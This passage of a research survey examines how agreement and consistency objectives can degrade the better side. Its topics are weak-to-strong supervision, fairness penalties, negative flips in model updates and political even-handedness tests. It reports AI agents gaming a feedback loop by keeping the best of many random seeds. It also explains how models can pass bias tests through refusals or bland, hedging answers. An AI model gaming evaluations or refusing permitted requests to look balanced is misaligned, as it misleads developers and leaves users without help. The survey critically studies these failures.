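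*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification. It measures disagreement with the KL divergence, weighted by the student's probabilities, whereas normal training weights it by the supervisor's. The student also averages the outputs of several simple classifiers, which makes the set of possible students close to convex. The guarantee applies to cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the right answer, but it does not apply to accuracy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a related inequality without assuming convexity.

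In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's tests on language and image datasets, students that disagreed more with their supervisors had lower loss, but the disagreement was consistently larger than the gain, partly because the students could not fit the truth exactly even when trained on correct labels. The disagreement and the gain matched more closely when the researchers scored everything against the answers of the best strong model. That satisfies the theorem's assumption, but a student then gets credit for moving closer to the strong model's answers even where those are wrong.

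Burns and colleagues saw students with much weaker supervisors improve and then get worse before finishing one pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding that moment required correct labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed simple image networks in *From Linear to Nonlinear* and found a similar pattern when data were plentiful. The student corrected wrong labels early in training, but training for too long could undo the improvement.

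A student can outperform its teacher without being a more powerful model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and student that use the same kind of linear model and training rule. The student does better only if the number of teacher-labelled examples is within a range. With too few examples, it learns too little, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's random errors.

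Some gaps in a supervisor's knowledge cannot be detected from its labels. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses a teacher that cannot represent one of the factors behind the right answers, and concludes that no amount of imitation can recover that factor, so the student would need prior knowledge of it.

### Relying on what the student already knows

Several newer methods depend heavily on the student's own knowledge. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for ways to train a model with 4 billion parameters to predict which chatbot answers people preferred, using labels from a model with 0.5 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap, while the agents recovered 97 per cent within five days.

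One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93 per cent, uses an agreement objective. It rewards the student for preferring the same answer when the two options swap places, and for being confident. Without the reward for confidence, the student could collapse into always giving each option a 50 per cent chance and still score perfectly. Even with that reward, a student that confidently prefers the worse answer in both orders scores perfectly.

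Such methods can fail when the student knows little about the task. One relied on predictions the student made before training, and it worked on mathematics but not on computer code, where those predictions were much weaker. When the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, performance improved by only half a point, which could be due to chance. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers suspect that a better way of asking for them would have helped.

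During the search, the agents also got feedback that a real weak supervisor could not give. They never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered. Some exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that scored best.

Trusting the supervisor only when it is confident also solves only part of the problem. Burns and colleagues found that keeping only the most confident weak labels helped when about 60 per cent of all labels were correct, but not when 70 to 80 per cent were. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes learning when to trust a weak teacher, warns that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student's training when the data differ from what the teacher knows.

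### How a supervisor could judge a disagreement

A student that correctly disagrees with its supervisor can look exactly like one that wrongly disagrees. Li and Cai show this using an example with three independent coin tosses, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student cannot represent v, so it learns 2u + z and always differs from the supervisor by 1. The truth is either ½u + v or its opposite, −½u − v.

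| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training makes the answers worse in the first case and better in the second. The inputs, the labels and the student's answers are the same in both, so the supervisor could not distinguish the cases even with unlimited unlabelled data.

A developer can use some correct answers from another source to find out whether the student or the supervisor is more accurate. On yes-or-no questions, the developer needs these answers only where the two disagree, and the student is more accurate if it is right on more than half of those questions. In the example with 100 questions, they disagreed on 16. The student was right on 13 of these and the supervisor on the other 3, so the student got 10 more right overall.

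The closer the student and supervisor are in accuracy on the questions where they disagree, the more of those questions the developer has to check. If the student is right in 81 per cent of disagreements, as it was there, a random sample of about 20 would usually be enough to show that it is better. If it is right in 52 per cent, the developer would need about 5,000. The supervisor cannot check the answers just by giving its opinion again, because it has already disagreed with the student on every one of these questions.

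## What the cases share and which one-sided remedies work

Agreement objectives can make the better component worse in all eight cases, but the evidence that they do is much stronger in some cases than in others.

| Case | What is compared | Better side | Could the worse side improve? | What moved | Evidence of levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people | Groups' recall or selection rates | Better-served group | Yes, with more false alarms | Better-served group fell; the other sometimes rose | Good that it can happen, little on how often |
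| Networks trained for equal accuracy | Groups' errors | Better-served group | Yes, with better data | Often both groups fell | Strong, but usually as harm to every group |
| Adversarial noise | Outputs on clean and noisy pictures | Clean output | Partly | Clean accuracy fell, robustness rose | Strong, from tests that held the clean side fixed |
| Misleading cues | Answers with and without a cue | Usually the answer without it | Yes | Mainly the cued answer | Little for wrong cues; correct cues lose influence, perhaps as a transfer |
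| Self-agreement rewards | Repeated answers to one question | Unknown without an answer key | Yes, if the right answer is common enough | All answers moved to the most common one | Strong for collapse, uncertain for single questions |
| Debates and teams | Agents' answers | Most expert agent | Yes, by copying the expert | Both sides moved towards a compromise | Good for ranking exercises, mixed elsewhere |
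| Ensembles | Members' predictions | Most accurate member | Often | Members moved together | Weak: large networks mostly kept their accuracy |
| Weak supervisors | A student's answers and its supervisor's labels | Usually the student | No, the labels stay fixed | Only the student | Limited: some students lost skill at chess, but most beat their supervisors |

### Similar failures that need different repairs

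Adversarial training is the clearest case of levelling down in the strict sense. When Waseda and colleagues held the clean side fixed, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by about 5 points and robustness hardly changed, so the earlier loss of accuracy had added almost no robustness. Several other results in the table look similar but have different causes.

Sometimes the worse part gets worse too. The recall penalty on CelebA lowered recall for both the better-served and worse-served groups, and the gap penalty for recognising wavy hair lowered both groups' accuracy. Protecting the better group's outputs would not be enough here, because the damage reaches both groups through the network they share. More varied training pictures helped both groups more reliably than any change to the penalty.

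A model can also learn to copy the worse side, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from an older, weaker model. A stop-gradient can't prevent this, so the developer has to choose a better target.

A collapse leaves no better side to protect. Once a model answers 0 to every question, comparing its answers with one another does not show that anything is wrong, so only information from outside the comparison can help.

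### When agreement harms the better side

Africa and Mani give a general formula for consistency training:

loss = average of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))

Here x is an input, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it or sampling an answer, f is the model's output or internal state, and d is a measure of distance. The correct answer does not appear in the formula, so whether this loss does harm depends on what else is in the objective and which of the two sides training can change.

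Three quantities make this more precise:

- p is how much the agreement term falls when the gap shrinks by one unit.
- a is how much the rest of the objective rises when the better component makes one more unit of error.
- b is how much the rest of the objective rises when the worse component makes one unit less.

If both components can move, training makes the better one worse when

a < p and a < b

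In the earlier calculation with error rates of 0.10 and 0.30, a was 1 and p was 0.4L, so the damage began once L exceeded 2.5. The inequalities combine four conditions: the objective rewards a smaller gap at any level of performance, the better component can change, making it worse is easier than improving the other, and no signal of quality is strong enough to prevent it from getting worse.

**The objective rewards a smaller gap.** The advertising simulations tested this condition. Levelling down was the most profitable policy under a parity rule alone, but not when the platform also had to maintain the number of important advertisements. Removing the gap from the objective does not prevent every kind of harm. GroupDRO's objective does not include the gap, but the method still left both groups worse off on most of the image datasets.

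**Training can change the better component.** The stop-gradient experiments on noisy pictures tested this condition directly. The better component can get worse even when the other is fixed, as when some students lost ability at chess although their weak supervisors' labels never changed. If the two components share a network, fixing the target doesn't completely protect the better one, as Gemini's small loss on questions without a cue showed.

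**Degrading is easier than improving.** In the hospital example, the easier option switched from levelling down to levelling up when group B was a tenth of the size. That result comes from arithmetic. There is less evidence from trained systems because researchers seldom measure how hard both options are.

This condition also assumes that some process is weighing those trade-offs, which is not always true. Debating agents follow instructions rather than minimise a loss. Experts in the Moon exercise compromised even though the others could have copied their rankings without losing anything. In large image networks with no gap on their training data, any damage from the penalty is a side effect.

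**The cases lack a strong enough signal of quality.** SimSiam, which has no labels, collapsed when Chen and He let both sides move. TRADES has labels and did not collapse, but its clean accuracy kept falling as the weight on agreement rose. Preventing levelling down therefore requires a signal of quality that is strong relative to the agreement term.

Voting can also improve a model without such a signal, but only as long as agreement is evidence of correctness.

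### What each remedy needs to know

The main remedies differ in the information they require.

| Remedy | What the developer must know | A good result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the better side fixed | Which side is better | About 5 points more clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Keeps the fixed side's mistakes |
| Set a minimum for every component | Each component's performance and an acceptable level | 81.8% accuracy at a minimum recall of 90%, against 77.6% for ordinary training | Better components may fall to the minimum |
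| Improve the worst component | Which component has the highest error | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA up from 61.7% to 68.1% | Other components may lose |
| Defer to the expert | Which agent knows most | Error on the Moon exercise down from 23.2 to 16.8 | Copies a wrongly chosen expert |
| Check against outside truth | Correct answers to some questions | Answers to 10% of problems kept training stable | Answers may be scarce or wrong |

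Minimum performance requirements, which Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend for classifiers, and objectives that target the worst-performing component can both be used without deciding in advance which side is better. But they need a measure of how well each component performs, which usually means correct labels for data outside the training set. A hospital can obtain such labels for groups of patients. A developer who rewards a model for agreeing with itself usually does so because there are no labels, and in that case neither remedy is available.

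Holding one side fixed reduces the need for labels, because a general judgement about which side is usually better can replace them. A clean picture is normally easier to recognise than a noisy one, and a prompt without a misleading suggestion normally gets a better answer. The judgement can still be wrong in individual cases, as it was when consistency training taught models to ignore users' correct suggestions.

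Deference has the same weakness, and knowing who the expert is may not be enough to make it work. According to research on human teams that Pappu and colleagues cite, a team can match its best member only if that expert can also demonstrate that a solution is right. A team of language models may therefore need both a reliable way to choose its expert and answers that the other agents can check.

Checking a sample of disagreements against an outside source of truth, as with students and their supervisors, can show a developer which side to hold fixed. The other remedies lack this information. But if the better side varies from case to case, as it does with updates to existing models, the result for the sample as a whole is a poor guide.

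### Updating a model without losing its right answers

A new version of a model can make fewer mistakes than the old one and still get wrong some things that the old one got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call each such mistake a *negative flip*. A *positive flip* is a mistake that the new version corrects. If all four quantities are shares of the same test set, then

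new error = old error − positive flips + negative flips

Negative flips occur even when the overall error doesn't change. Two networks of the same design, trained on ImageNet from different random starting points, were both 78.3 per cent accurate but differed on 10.4 per cent of the pictures. If the flips were evenly divided, replacing one network with the other would correct mistakes on 5.2 per cent of the pictures and introduce them on another 5.2 per cent.

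Copying the old model exactly would eliminate negative flips, but it would also eliminate every improvement. Yan and colleagues wanted the new model to copy the old one only where the old one was right. Their method, *focal distillation*, adds an agreement term to the ordinary classification loss:

agreement term = sum of (α + β × R) × distance(new output, old output)

R is 1 for training pictures that the old model classified correctly and 0 for the rest. The old model's outputs stay fixed, and the correct labels determine which of them get extra weight. Setting α to 0 makes the new model copy the old model's outputs only where R is 1. Setting β to 0 makes it copy all the outputs equally, which is ordinary distillation.

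The researchers tried several settings on ImageNet, using the same small network design, ResNet-18, for both versions of the model. The old version's error was 30.24 per cent.

| What the new model copies | α | β | New error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Only the old model's successes | 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Everything equally | 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% |
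| Everything, with more weight on successes | 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Everything, with much more weight on successes | 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

Training the new model to copy only the old model's successes worked poorly. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old model's behaviour from all the pictures before it can reproduce the old model's successes on new pictures. The best version was therefore only partly one-sided, because it also copied the old model's mistakes, with one-sixth of the weight it gave to successes.

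The drawback is that positive flips, which can be calculated from the equation above, also fall. With the best setting, negative flips fell from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, but positive flips fell from 6.39 to 2.12 per cent. The new model had become more like the old one, both where the old one was right and where it was wrong. When the two models are equally good, this loses almost no accuracy.

Copying the old model does more harm when the new model is better. When Yan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, one form of focal distillation reduced negative flips from 4.89 to 2.90 per cent and positive flips from 9.28 to 6.82 per cent, so the new model's error rose by about half a point. In another test, the old model was smaller and had also trained on half the data. Copying it reduced negative flips by 1.2 points but raised the new model's error from 23.81 to 28.56 per cent.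 The method levelled down the new model, even though it was meant to copy mainly what the old one did well.

A simpler alternative trains the new model on the correct labels instead of the old model's outputs, while still giving extra weight to pictures that the old model got right. In the update to ResNet-50, this reduced negative flips to 3.78 per cent and lowered the error from 25.85 to 24.41 per cent. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, it made both worse, so it is not a dependable substitute.

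Agreement can also come from better models, without any copying. Two separately trained ensembles of 16 ResNet-18 networks each had an error of about 26 per cent, and replacing one ensemble with the other produced only 1.70 per cent negative flips. Running 16 networks takes a lot of compute, but *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the networks' weights into a single model reduced negative flips just as well.

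### Later methods and a limit on losses

Adding new classes makes negative flips more likely, because the updated model can mistake images the old model recognised for one of the new classes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant to the new classes' scores during training and removes it afterwards. The old classes therefore need a wider margin during training, which gives them an advantage once the constant is removed. The method also trains the network to match correct predictions from the old model and from a new model trained separately on all the classes.

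On ImageNet, this reduced negative flips from 9.15 to 6.09 per cent, compared with 8.09 per cent for focal distillation using the same measure of distance. Error on the old classes fell from 28.40 to 24.68 per cent, but error on all classes hardly changed, from 32.88 to 32.76 per cent, so error on the new classes must have risen. The improvement on the old classes seems to have come at the expense of the new ones, and Ricci and colleagues warn that protecting the old classes too strongly can badly damage performance on the new ones.

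*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to language models. It trains a small set of added parameters for the new version, using text with known correct tokens. The model being trained learns to copy the new version on tokens it predicts correctly and the old version on the rest. This reduced negative flips by up to 40 per cent, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

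Once a model is in use, nobody supplies the correct answers to check its outputs against. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs that a new language model had answered a question wrong that its predecessor had answered right. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey.

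On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence was a good warning sign only among questions the old model had got right. Among these, a question the new model got wrong (a negative flip) had an 82 to 85 per cent chance of looking riskier than one it got right. Across all questions, the chance fell to 59 to 63 per cent, where 50 is guessing. Much of the signal's apparent value came from already knowing that the old answer was right.

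Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model. Of the three updates they discuss in detail, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a small programming test. In the other two, switching to the old model lost about as many right answers as it restored.

Another approach is to limit how many right answers an update may lose. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, used it to improve a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. For questions with no valid answer, the model should have chosen "none of the above". A separate scorer estimates whether each question is answerable. If the score is too low, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Otherwise it keeps the answer, so the only right answers it can lose are those it replaces.

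Zhang chose the threshold on separate data so that the veto stayed within a set limit on lost answers. The table compares the results on 5,626 ordinary questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

| Method | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6% | – | – |
| Veto, no losses allowed | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, losses up to 0.5% allowed | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
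| Veto at the scorer's default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| Further training with a picture-matching signal | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |

Overall accuracy is not enough to detect such losses. In the last row, the further training reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by only 0.37 points, because the 41 corrections offset most of the 62 losses. The veto avoids this, but it can never correct a wrong answer to an ordinary question. It also needs labelled data to set the threshold, and a budget that holds on those data may not hold exactly on new questions.

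### Even-handedness tests and unhelpful answers

Tests of political bias in chatbots often compare a model's answers to matching requests from opposing sides. If developers use the results to train or choose models, the test becomes an agreement objective, and a model might do well on it by answering both sides equally badly.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to defend Democratic healthcare policies and one to defend Republican healthcare policies. Another model graded the responses. Under the instructions in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counts as even-handed only if the grader rates the two responses "similarly helpful" rather than rating one better. Two equally thin essays or two refusals could therefore pass.

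Anthropic scores refusals and how often responses mention opposing views separately from even-handedness. A model that refused both sides would have a high refusal rate, even if its even-handedness score looked good. Anthropic does not separately score the quality of each answer, so two short, bland essays could go unnoticed.

The published results do not suggest that models scored well by refusing requests. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 per cent, and had the lowest even-handedness score, 66 per cent. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent with almost no refusals. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent and refused 5 per cent of requests. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports similar scores for the company's newer models, 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. With scores this close to the maximum, the test can hardly show whether the answers themselves are improving.

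The choice of grader also matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which a response said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, without doing what the user had asked. The Claude grader failed those pairs. The two graders differed most over Llama 4.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead scores each response separately. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five political slants for each topic. The grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. A model that refused everything would do badly on the last. But none of the five measures how useful or thorough an answer is, so a brief neutral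 reply could still score well.

Matching refusals can affect other tests' results more directly. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 5,600 pairs of prompts about violations of international law, swapping the aggressor and the victim. A refusal counts as bias only if the model discusses the other version, so a model could lower its bias score by refusing both versions of every prompt. For countries in conflict or tension, average scores ranged from 2.87 out of 15, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to 4.96, for Qwen3.5-122B. Abboud and colleagues also report a score for pairs in which the model neither refused nor rejected the scenario's premise.

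Counting only unequal refusals has the same weakness. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), published by the model's developer, gives a refusal mismatch of 1.2 per cent on political questions. A model that refused every question would have a mismatch of zero, so the figure means little without the overall refusal rate, which the report measures separately.

The risk is greater when even-handedness becomes a goal of training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an attempt to improve even-handedness with 3,240 new prompt pairs based on Anthropic's categories. Phan, Kim and colleagues warn in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) that rewarding a balanced tone alone pushes a model towards hedging and refusal. Rewarding helpfulness alone encourages the model to adopt whatever slant the user asks for.

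Their solution for the prompts that train balance is to multiply two scores:

reward = balance × helpfulness

Suppose balance and helpfulness are each scored from 0 to 1. A perfectly balanced refusal gets 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness, while a useful but slanted answer gets 0.2 for balance and 0.7 for helpfulness. Adding the scores ranks the refusal higher, 1 to 0.9. Multiplying them gives the refusal 0 and the useful answer 0.14, so training no longer rewards making both sides' answers useless.

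Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way and, on other prompts, rewarded only helpfulness. Its balance score rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent, which looks like levelling up. The trained model also beat every leading model they tested, including GPT-5.5, which scored 38.0 and 76.3 per cent. That comparison favours the trained model, because its training used the same list of biased techniques as the test.

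The researchers call their second measure "helpfulness consistency", but it is the average helpfulness of all the responses, so a model that refuses everyone gets a low score. The average can't show whether one side gets less help, since scores of 100 and 80 per cent have the same average as two scores of 90.

Reporting the level for each side would reveal both problems. *Polistemics* (2026), which tests how models present political parties' positions, comes close by reporting an overall quality score and the spread between the best-served and worst-served parties. With good source material, scores for German parties ranged from 94 to 99 per cent. When the relevant information was missing, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below its scores for the others. A reader can tell from such figures whether a smaller spread came from better answers for Die Linke or worse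 answers for everyone else.

### When both sides should move

One-sided remedies depend on choosing the right side, so moving both sides can be safer when the choice is uncertain. Suppose two models estimate a number, and their errors are independent and average zero. The better model has an average squared error of 1 and the worse one an average squared error of v. If both move to the midpoint between their estimates, their average squared error becomes

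(1 + v) ÷ 4

This is less than 1 whenever v is less than 3, so two moderately unequal models do better if both move to their midpoint than if both copy the better one.

If v is 5, the midpoint has an error of 1.5 and copying the better model gives an error of 1. But a developer who chooses the better model with probability q gets an average error of

q + 5(1 − q)

This is below 1.5 only if q is greater than 0.875, so the developer would have to choose correctly more than seven times in eight for copying to be worthwhile. Shared errors weaken the case for the midpoint because they don't cancel out, and multiple-choice answers have no midpoint.

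Teams of language models face a similar choice. Compromise reduced their experts' influence but also protected the teams from a saboteur. Unless a team can reliably tell experts from saboteurs, giving every member some influence may be better than deferring to one.

Moving both sides is also reasonable when one side can gain only if the other loses, as when a hospital has a fixed number of scans. The hospital then has to decide whether the transfer is fair.

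Agreement can be useful even when it makes neither side more accurate. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that when a new model can't give a right answer, it should repeat the old model's mistake, because users may have learned to work around that mistake. Someone who knows that a program always misreads one kind of date can correct for it, but may not notice a new error. This is a reason to keep familiar mistakes only when the new model can't correct them.

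In politics, unequal treatment may itself be the harm. Phan and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 wrote a strong attack on Christianity but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam. Its developer could close the gap by having it write both or neither. Refusing both would help nobody who asked, and would be levelling down if measured by helpfulness. But if the unequal responses imply that one group of believers deserves less respect than another, refusing both removes that insult, a benefit that a helpfulness score does not measure.
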